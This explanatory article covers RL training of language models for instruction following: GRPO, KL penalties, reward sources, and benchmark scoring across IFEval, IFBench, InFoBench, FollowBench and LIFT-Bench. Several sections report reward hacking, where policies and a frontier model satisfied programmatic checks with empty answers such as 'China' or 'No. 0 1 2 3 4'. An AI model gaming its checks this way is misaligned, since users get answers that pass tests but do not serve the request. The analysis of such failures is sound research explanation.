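# Reward and instruction-following accuracy during reinforcement learning of language models

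## Reward, constraints and the two quantities tracked during training

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers have the model answer many prompts, give each answer a score called the reward, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Instruction-following accuracy is a benchmark score that measures how often the model's answers follow the instructions in their prompts. Developers can plot both against training steps. Reward and accuracy often rise together, but a model can also get near-perfect reward with answers that no user would want. Accuracy can also be measured in several ways, and the results don't always move in the same direction.

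### One prompt, three answers

A user might write, "Explain how vaccines work. Use the word 'antibodies' at least twice and write no more than 40 words." The first sentence is the request, the task the user wants done. The second contains two constraints, conditions that the answer must also meet. Here are three possible answers.

| Answer | "Antibodies" twice | At most 40 words | Explains vaccines |
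|---|---|---|---|
| "A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a germ. The body responds by making antibodies and memory cells. If the real germ arrives later, those cells produce antibodies fast enough to prevent most illness." | yes | yes | yes |
| "A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a germ, and the body keeps a memory of it. When the real germ arrives, the response is faster and stronger." | no | yes | yes |
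| "Antibodies, antibodies." | yes | yes | no |

A short program can fill in the two middle columns but not the last one. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, where prompts combine a task with output constraints that software can check.

Constraint satisfaction is how often answers meet the stated constraints. Response quality is how well an answer serves the request, usually as rated by a judge, a language model that scores answers. On constraint satisfaction, "Antibodies, antibodies." scores the same as the full explanation and higher than the explanation that lacks the keyword, though most readers would rank the three differently.

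*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large commercial-grade model, gave a response similar to the two-word answer. Given a request alone, the model wrote an explanation that three judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passes the check but was rated 2.00 by the judges.

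### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. In each training iteration, the policy samples several answers, called rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

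The policy is never shown a correct answer, so training can only strengthen responses it already produces occasionally. If "Antibodies, antibodies." appears once in a few hundred rollouts and scores well, training makes it slightly more likely. It then appears more often and receives more reward.

Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from where it started. Most versions therefore subtract a cost for distance, and the full objective is

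$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

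$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the coefficient β as controlling the trade-off between staying near the starting model and increasing reward, with a larger β keeping the model closer to its starting point. The penalty applies to any change in the model's behavior, whether the change is good or bad.

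The value of β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics problems, used 0.04. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001 for instruction following, and Pyatkin and colleagues used 0 when they trained base models, which have had no previous training as assistants. Two recent papers on mathematics, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop the term altogether. *AgentMath* does so to make exploration easier. In runs like these, the optimiser works almost only on the reward, so a flaw in the reward matters more.

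### Advantages: scoring a rollout against its group

A raw reward of 0.8 means little by itself. If the policy's other answers to the same prompt scored 0.3, then 0.8 is worth reinforcing, and if they all scored 1 it isn't. The number that drives the update is therefore the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate what to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

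$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later used GRPO to train a reasoning model. The main instruction-following experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues and of Yoon and colleagues also use it. Group sizes range from 8 rollouts per prompt in Yoon and colleagues' runs to 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

Suppose the three vaccine answers form one group and the reward is the share of constraints met. The rewards are 1, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The full explanation and "Antibodies, antibodies." both get an advantage of +0.71. The decent explanation without the keyword gets −1.41, so the update makes it less likely. The original GRPO formula slightly favors "Antibodies, antibodies." over the full explanation, because it averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. A two-word answer therefore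 gets a larger update per token than a 38-word answer with the same advantage.

If every rollout in a group receives the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no advantage signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies reward saturation, the case in which all the rollouts for a prompt receive the same high score. For the vaccine prompt, if a policy produced only full explanations and two-word ones, all its rollouts would score 1 and the reward would not favor the full explanations.

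The choice of algorithm also affects what a reward curve shows, so curves from different algorithms are not always comparable. PPO, as developers usually apply it to language models, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so its rewards are the scores without the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that PPO's method penalises divergence summed over the whole answer, which may discourage long answers.

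### Where the reward comes from

Nothing in the loop depends on how the score arises, and three sources are common.

The oldest for chat models is a learned preference model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a person or another model marking the one it prefers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give the standard training rule, which maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

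where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and σ the logistic function. The rule widens the gap between their scores. A model trained this way can score any answer to any prompt, including an explanation of vaccines. But its score is an estimate of what people like, and the optimiser will find the places where the estimate is wrong.

Checking answers with code avoids the estimate, an approach Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the KL-penalised objective but replaced the preference model with a function that returns a fixed reward if an answer is correct and zero otherwise. About half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were requests with checkable constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues call the version for constraints IF-RLVR. Code that counts words is consistent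 and unaffected by flattery, but it doesn't measure whether the words explain anything. Many conditions that users care about, such as "keep it friendly" or "don't assume I know biology", have no such check.

For those conditions, developers can use a judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) combines judged criteria with programmatic checks in one reward for writing documents. Its judge reads one section of a document, rates it from 1 to 5 against a single criterion, and counts the criterion as met at 4 or above. The reward then depends on the content of the answer, but also on the judge's mistakes. In a comparison with human labels on 305 cases, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 sections that people had marked as failing, so a policy trained against it can earn reward for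 some sections that people would fail.

A verifier is any procedure, whether code or a model, that decides whether a criterion is met. "Verifiable" in RLVR therefore means that a check exists, regardless of how much of what the user wants it captures.

### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

Training reward is the average score of the policy's own rollouts on training prompts. Three other measurements are accuracy on new prompts with the same types of constraint as the training data, accuracy on constraint types that never appeared in training (held-out constraints), and response quality. Papers describe any of these three as instruction following, so it helps to check which one a chart shows.

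In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with IF-RLVR, and it became better at following constraints but scored lower on general chat. Accuracy rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, a benchmark whose constraint types were in the training data, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which contains only constraint types kept out of training. On AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark scored by a judge, the result fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The run succeeded at teaching constraints, but the first two benchmarks alone would not have revealed the decline in chat performance.

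Training reward can rise faster than accuracy, even on the constraint types used in training. One cause is partial credit. If every prompt has three constraints and the typical answer goes from meeting one to meeting two, a reward based on the share met doubles, but the score on a benchmark that only counts answers meeting all three may not change. Average reward also doesn't show whether progress is even across constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) found that gains from checked constraints were concentrated in formatting, punctuation and length, where satisfaction came near its ceiling. Constraints that depended on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language, improved little. The policy may also have overfitted to its training prompts.

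Held-out accuracy can lag because a policy can learn to follow particular constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models in 2025 had this problem. Even small models commonly scored above 80 on IFEval, which has 25 constraint templates, while strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 on the new constraint types in IFBench. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, since IFBench's designers deliberately chose challenging constraints.

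Response quality can also fall simply because a reward based on programmatic checks doesn't include it. Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on lexical constraint checks. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median answer to validation prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The policy answered "China" and received full reward.

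Training can also hurt performance outside instruction following. Lambert and colleagues trained separately on two sets of mathematics problems and on constraints, and in all three cases both the training reward and the matching test score improved. But the average score across all their evaluations usually fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grew, with an exception in one set of runs.

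### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designers of a training run want a model that answers the request and respects the constraints, but they train on a narrower score that they can compute, called a proxy reward. All three reward sources above produce proxies, including the exact ones. For example, a word counter measures length exactly, but a response can have the right number of words and still answer the request badly.

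Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it. Training can produce it without any cunning on the model's part. The answer "China" scored 1.0, so the optimiser made similar answers more likely.

Poor accuracy on held-out constraints is usually a sign of overfitting rather than over-optimisation. Lambert's textbook distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, from over-optimisation, where the model does improve on the proxy but the proxy diverges from the true goal. More varied training data may fix overfitting, but it won't fix over-optimisation if the proxy has the same flaw on every added example.

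Some loss of quality comes from the constraints themselves rather than from reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The best such sentence will be a worse summary than one written freely, so a policy that starts obeying constraints it used to ignore should lose some quality for this reason alone. Yoon and colleagues' results make it hard to attribute the whole loss to this. Across five model configurations, IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 on average and cut response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training and so had no new ones to obey.

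## How benchmarks score whether constraints are met

An answer to a prompt with two constraints can meet one and miss the other. Some benchmarks count that as half a success and others as a failure, and papers that report an "IFEval score" don't all calculate it the same way. Some benchmarks check constraints with code and others use a judge, and the two methods make different mistakes.

### IFEval: counting by prompt or by constraint

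*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark limited to 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. The researchers wanted to avoid human raters, who are slow and expensive, and judge models, which can be wrong. The constraints include a minimum number of words, a banned keyword, an answer entirely in lowercase, a title inside double angle brackets, and a response without commas.

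IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. The team appended randomly chosen constraints to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model might do well by recognising one fixed phrasing.

There are two ways to add up the results. Let v_ij be 1 if the answer to prompt i passes the check for its j-th constraint, and 0 if it fails. Prompt i has m_i constraints, and there are N prompts. Then

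$$\text{prompt-level}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}v_{ij},\qquad \text{constraint-level}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}v_{ij}}{\sum_{i}m_i}.$$

The product is 1 only if the answer passes every check, so prompt-level accuracy gives no partial credit. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the benchmark that the model met. Zhou and colleagues call this "instruction-level" accuracy because they call each constraint an instruction.

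Here is a benchmark with three prompts:

| Prompt | Constraints | Constraints met | All met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | no |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes |

The model fully satisfied two of three prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 67%. It met five of six constraints, so its constraint-level accuracy is 83%.

The gap between constraint-level and prompt-level accuracy widens as prompts gain constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all n constraints in a prompt with probability 0.9^n. That is 81% for two constraints, 73% for three, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The model's accuracy on each constraint is the same in every case, so a low prompt-level score can simply mean that the prompts have many constraints.

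By the same arithmetic, if training raises the success rate per constraint from 90% to 95%, accuracy on five-constraint prompts rises from 59% to 77%. A training curve for prompt-level accuracy can therefore look much steeper than one for constraint-level accuracy, even with the same model and answers.

### Strict and loose scoring

Programs can wrongly reject answers that meet a constraint. For example, if a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute each accuracy twice. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, while loose scoring checks eight versions of it and counts the constraint as met if any version passes.

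Three edits produce the eight versions:

- deleting the asterisks that mark bold and italic type
- deleting the first line, to skip openings such as "Sure, here it is:"
- deleting the last line, to skip closings such as "Hope it helps."

The versions are the unedited answer plus every combination of one, two or three edits.

The vaccine prompt from the previous section allows 40 words. An answer with 38 words of explanation under the line "Sure, here is a short explanation:" has 44 words. It fails strict scoring and passes loose scoring, which seems fair. But a 60-word explanation split evenly across two lines also passes loose scoring, because deleting either line leaves 30 words. Zhou and colleagues point out this weakness for word counts and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

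The loose rule also applies to each constraint separately. Suppose an answer uses "antibodies" twice, both times in its first line, and is under 40 words only if that line is removed. The full text passes the keyword check and the shortened text passes the length check, so the answer gets full marks even though neither text meets both constraints.

Two ways of counting and two levels of strictness give four scores. GPT-4's results in 2023 were:

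| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| By constraint | 83.6 | 85.4 |

The highest and lowest of the four scores are 8.5 points apart, even though all four are computed from the same answers. Papers differ in which scores they report. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the two strict scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which for GPT-4 would give 81.3. Yoon and colleagues use loose prompt-level accuracy for their IFBench results. A gain of a few points from one paper to another may therefore come from a different metric rather than a better model.

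### IFBench and the saturation of IFEval

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated strong models well. GPT-5 scored 95.9 in tests by Dong, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, 2025). A score that high doesn't show whether a model can follow constraints in general or only the 25 types in IFEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test this, with 58 new constraint types in 300 prompts. They collected some constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, keeping only those that a Python function could check. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and only from conversations not in the public release. Annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The scoring has strict and loose versions, as in IFEval.

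Many of the constraints are harder than IFEval's. Some examples are:

- end every sentence with an emoji
- alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables
- keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
- list the European capitals above 45 degrees latitude, from north to south

The last of these also tests geography, so a model can fail it while following the instruction. Difficulty varies a lot between categories. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues used as a starting point scored 45.3 on IFBench's counting constraints and 7.0 on its word-level constraints, such as the one about syllables.

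Models often miss constraints by a wide margin. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows scored answers from one reference model, which passed 28.1% of the items. One prompt required five keywords at set frequencies, including "labyrinth" five times. The model wrote "labyrinth" ten times in a single sentence.

The IFBench scores below 50 in the previous section date from mid-2025, when the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's o3 scored higher and was the only leading model to outscore the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained specifically on constraints. These scores are more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

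### Benchmarks that use judges

For requirements that code can't check, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split each instruction into simple yes/no questions for a judge.

One of their prompts asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative. Each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. They split the prompt into eight yes-or-no questions. Some check constraints, such as whether every review is one sentence long, and others check the request itself, such as whether the text contains hotel reviews at all. Small slips count as failures, so a single two-sentence review gets a "no" on the length question, and an otherwise correct answer scores seven out of eight.

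InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Its metric, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of all the questions that get a "yes". The formula is the same as for constraint-level accuracy, but a judge gives the verdicts instead of a program. Instructions with more questions carry more weight. If a model gets seven of eight on the hotel reviews and three of three on a simpler prompt, its ratio is 10/11, or 91%, while the average of the two prompts' scores is 94%.

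Splitting instructions into yes/no questions seems to make human scoring more consistent. Qin and colleagues had three experts rate answers from five models, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The experts agreed more when they used the questions, especially on complex instructions. Some questions are still subjective, such as whether a questionnaire is "helpful". The team also compared replacements for the experts. Crowd workers were cheaper but less accurate, while GPT-4 was accurate, fast and cheap enough for the team to use it on the whole benchmark.

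FollowBench (2024) tests what happens as constraints accumulate. Each task has five levels, and each level adds one constraint. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or following an example. Yoon and colleagues report its three metrics:

- Hard Satisfaction Rate (HSR) is the percentage of answers that meet every constraint.
- Soft Satisfaction Rate (SSR) is the average share of constraints that each answer meets.
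- Consistent Satisfaction Levels (CSL) is the average number of levels in a row, starting from the first, at which the model meets every constraint.

Suppose a model meets every constraint at levels 1, 2 and 4 of a task, two of three at level 3, and four of five at level 5. Its HSR is 3/5, or 60%. Its SSR is 89%, because it met most of the constraints at the two failed levels. Its CSL is 2, because its run of consecutive successes ended at level 3, so the success at level 4 doesn't count. CSL is the metric most sensitive to an early failure. FollowBench scores also depend on the judge, which can differ between papers. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning*, for instance, uses GPT-4o-mini.

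ComplexBench (2024) adds logical structure, with 1,150 human-written instructions that include conditions and sequences as well as simple lists. Each instruction has about four constraints. An instruction might ask the model to translate a text if it is in French and summarise it otherwise, so the right check depends on which branch applies. Rules and GPT-4 are used together to score the responses. ComplexBench also reports results by type of constraint, including a "utility" type that covers whether the answer is useful and factually correct.

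AdvancedIF (2026) has 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and the average prompt has between six and ten criteria. It tests whether models can meet many requirements in a single request, remember instructions from earlier in a conversation, and obey a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The overall pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion, and the micro pass rate is the share of criteria met across all answers.

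The two rates can differ widely. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in its reasoning mode on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts. It met 77.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 41.1% of prompts. That is still higher than the roughly 22% expected if failures were independent and each prompt had six criteria. Failures probably cluster on the harder prompts, and prompts with few criteria also raise the figure. The calculation with 90% and five constraints therefore correctly shows that scores fall as constraints are added, but it probably exaggerates how fast.

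### LIFT-Bench: tying each constraint to a section

In all the benchmarks above, a constraint normally applies to the whole answer. People who ask for a long document often have requirements for particular parts of it, such as a table in one section or a paragraph in German in another. Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Bench around such requests. Each of its 784 tasks asks the model to draft a document on a given topic. Most also give an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and explain how the championships began and why they matter. Code checks the language and the keyword, while a judge checks the content.

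The score for a task with an outline is

$$0.1\times(\text{share of structure checks passed})+0.9\times(\text{share of other constraints met}).$$

A draft that follows the outline exactly and meets six of eight other constraints scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775. For tasks without an outline, the score is just the share of constraints met.

LIFT-Bench includes content requirements so that an empty document can't score well. Goldstein and colleagues expect an answer that meets every formatting constraint without a meaningful document to score close to zero, but the formula only partly guarantees this. A model that copies the outline and stops gets at most 0.1. However, the 90% group contains checks on keyword counts, languages and emoji counts as well as the content requirements. If such checks make up half of that group, a model that also passes them could get 0.55 with no useful content. It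 is still harder to score well with empty text on LIFT-Bench than on IFEval or IFBench.

LIFT-Bench scores also depend on a judge model, Gemma-4-31B. On the 305 human-labelled cases from the previous section, Goldstein and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.73, which is the average of the F1 for passing answers and the F1 for failing ones. F1 combines precision, the share of cases the judge puts in a class that belong there, and recall, the share of cases belonging there that the judge finds. Calculated from the published counts, F1 is about 0.90 for passing answers and 0.56 for failing ones, so the judge is much better at recognising good answers than bad ones. It accepted 221 of the 227 answers that people accepted, but also 45 of the 78 that people rejected. LIFT-Bench scores on judged constraints are therefore probably too high.

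The share of answers accepted depends heavily on the judge. On the same 305 cases, people accepted 74% of the answers, Gemma-4-31B accepted 87%, and an older judge, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted 52%. When Gemma-4-31B read the full request and the whole document instead of the relevant passage, its acceptance rate rose to 96% (292 of 305) and its macro-F1 fell to 0.54. Goldstein and colleagues think that a judge with a long document mostly fails to find the right passage. The same problem could affect any benchmark that asks a judge about one detail of a long answer.

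LIFT-Bench has two kinds of task. Structured tasks have an outline, with each constraint attached to a section. Flat tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole answer, as in IFEval. These are the average scores of six of the models:

| Model | Structured | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
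| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models do much worse on flat tasks, even though flat tasks have far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks with at most ten constraints, and all but one of the models still did significantly worse on the flat ones. One likely reason is that all the constraints in a flat task apply to the same text. A keyword count, a language and a required table are easier to satisfy in three separate sections than in the same text. Some constraints may also conflict, because the software that generates the tasks doesn't check each task's full list for contradictions. A harsh judge is a less likely explanation, since judges become more lenient when they read a whole answer.

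The ranking of models also changes, with GPT-5.5 first of nine leading models on structured tasks and fifth on flat ones. A model's rank on IFEval or IFBench, where every constraint applies to the whole response, may therefore not predict how well it handles a document with separate requirements for each section.

Structured tasks also let researchers add constraints to one section and measure the effect on another. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document lowered a section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Small models seem to follow an instruction less reliably when there are many others, even if the others apply to different parts of the text.

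### Faulty checks

Programmatic checks are consistent, but a faulty check can repeat the same error across many answers. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on up to 20 instructions at once, includes an audit of its own checks in which people labelled sample answers without seeing the programs' results. The audit found that one program mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. After that bug was fixed, 18 of the 19 audited checks agreed with the human labels on every sample. The remaining check, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 answers. Each check was audited on only 15 to 31 samples, so rarer errors could remain.

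Checks can also pass answers that violate a constraint. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one IFBench answer as correct for a prompt that asks for quotations nested at least three levels deep, alternating between double and single quotation marks. The answer nests them only two levels deep, with a single-quoted phrase inside a double-quoted sentence. It also contains apostrophes, as in "one's", and a program that counts these as quotation marks could wrongly pass it.

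Scoring errors sometimes come from the prompt rather than the program. Dong and colleagues ran an automatic validity check on IFEval's 541 original prompts. Many of the prompts it flagged were flawed or ambiguous, and the team corrected them before testing any models. Such errors matter most when scores are high. A model with 95.9% accuracy fails only about 22 of the 541 prompts, so a few flawed prompts can change the ranking of the top models.

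### Small changes in wording

A benchmark usually tests each request in one wording. Dong and colleagues examined what happens when the wording changes. They first took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. The small open model Qwen3-8B was highly sensitive to the number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made it fail many prompts.

IFEval++ contains nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt. Three add a constraint that the scoring ignores, to test whether it distracts the model. The other three change the constraint's value or the task around it. A new metric, reliable@k, counts a test case as a success only if the model passes all k prompts in a set.

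GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, scored 95.9 on the original prompts alone. Its score was 90.4 when it also had to pass the three rewordings, 88.7 with the changed constraints and tasks, and 86.5 with the distracting constraints. Over all ten prompts, it scored 78.4. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0 to 22.2.

GPT-5's score drops partly because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures cluster on particular test cases. The drop therefore shows that a pass on one wording is weaker evidence of a dependable skill than it appears, not that GPT-5 is worse at the variants than at the originals. Model rankings can also change when reliability is measured. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on ordinary accuracy and 7th on reliable@10.

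### Passing without answering the request

Even a perfect check in IFEval or IFBench measures only whether an answer meets the constraint. Yoon and colleagues tested how much this matters for frontier models by giving them IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Programs checked whether answers met the constraints. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated how well each answer served the request from 1 to 10, and the team averaged their ratings.

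Without constraints, all the models gave high-quality answers. Adding constraints lowered the quality, and it fell most for the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. Overall, models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to give lower-quality answers. This comparison includes the example in the previous section, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and its quality score fell from 9.33 to 2.00.

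Each model answers the same request with and without constraints, so a low score with constraints can't be due to ignorance of the subject. But some of the fall in quality has other causes. The judges rate each answer against the request without seeing the constraint, so an emoji after every sentence may look odd to them. Some constraints also make it difficult to write a good answer, as described in the previous section. Neither point explains the DeepSeek example, since an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers and still be useful. That example is a single answer, though, not DeepSeek's average.

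The pattern across models is also only a correlation, since models differ in many ways besides how closely they follow constraints. In an earlier analysis, Pyatkin and colleagues found that the relationship varies between models. Among four models from 2024 and 2025, Tülu 3 70B's constraint accuracy had the strongest positive correlation with judges' scores, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's had the most negative one. A model can therefore satisfy constraints without making its answer worse, but a benchmark that measures only constraints can't detect when the answer does get worse. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, bases its instruction-following results on IFBench's constraint scores alone.

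A simple partial fix is to set a minimum standard for the answer. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, uses a version of IFEval scoring that gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever constraints it meets. This would catch a page of repeated keywords, but not a fluent sentence in the right language that meets every constraint and ignores the question.

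## How constraint checks are turned into a training reward

A benchmark can report several scores for one set of answers, but GRPO needs a single number for each rollout. When a prompt has three constraints, developers have to combine three verdicts into one reward, and different ways of combining them reinforce different answers. They also have to choose prompts carefully, because if the policy always passes or always fails a prompt, every rollout for it gets an advantage of zero.

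### From a request to a set of verdicts

Pyatkin and colleagues built their training prompts from ordinary requests in the public Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. They added at least one constraint to each request, and up to six in some runs, and filled in variables such as the number of sentences. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types written for training. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

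Randomly chosen constraints can contradict each other, such as requiring an answer to be entirely in lowercase and entirely in capitals. The team kept a dictionary of conflicting constraints and didn't combine the ones it listed. This prevents anticipated conflicts, but not constraints that clash with the request itself or sets of constraints that are possible but far beyond the policy's ability.

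Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, avoided many conflicts between constraints by working backwards from existing answers. A language model read an answer and listed constraints that the answer already met, and the team added those constraints to the original request. If the list is right, at least one answer meets all of them. Language models are poor at judging length, so scripts set the length limits from the answer's actual length.

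In both projects, the policy then samples 16 rollouts for each prompt, and a program checks each constraint that code can test. Pyatkin and colleagues combine the verdicts in a weighted sum over the n constraints:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i.$$

Here v_i is the reward from the i-th check, m_i is a multiplier and w_i is a weight. If the scaling is the same for every constraint, the reward is proportional to the number of constraints met. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by the same number doesn't change the advantages. Rewarding the number of constraints met therefore gives the same advantages as rewarding the share met. Unequal weights do matter, because they affect which of two partly successful answers scores higher.

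The main alternative gives a reward only when an answer meets every constraint. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, define the two options as

$$r_{\text{rate}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k,\qquad r_{\text{all}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}c_k,$$

where K is the number of constraints and c_k is 1 if the answer meets the k-th one and 0 otherwise. The all-or-nothing reward is the training version of prompt-level accuracy. The fractional reward resembles constraint-level accuracy, except that every prompt counts equally however many constraints it has.

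### Four rollouts under two rewards

Suppose the vaccine prompt has three constraints: use "antibodies" at least twice, write at most 40 words and use no commas. The policy samples four rollouts, which meet three, two, two and one of the constraints.

| Rollout | "Antibodies" twice | At most 40 words | No commas | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
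| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | no | yes | no | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional rewards have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.67)/0.24, or +1.41. The all-or-nothing rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so A's advantage is +1.73.

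With the fractional reward, the update makes A more likely and D less likely. B and C have exactly average rewards, so they don't contribute to the update. With the all-or-nothing reward, B, C and D all become less likely by the same amount, even though B might only need one comma removed. The policy still learns to write answers like A, but the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from worse failures.

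The two rewards differ more when no rollout meets every constraint. If the policy had sampled a second answer like B instead of A, the all-or-nothing rewards would all be 0, and so would the advantages. The fractional reward would give advantages of +0.58 to the three answers that meet two constraints and −1.73 to D, so training would reinforce answers that each break a constraint. This can help the policy learn to meet every constraint, but the policy may also keep producing answers that meet only some of them.

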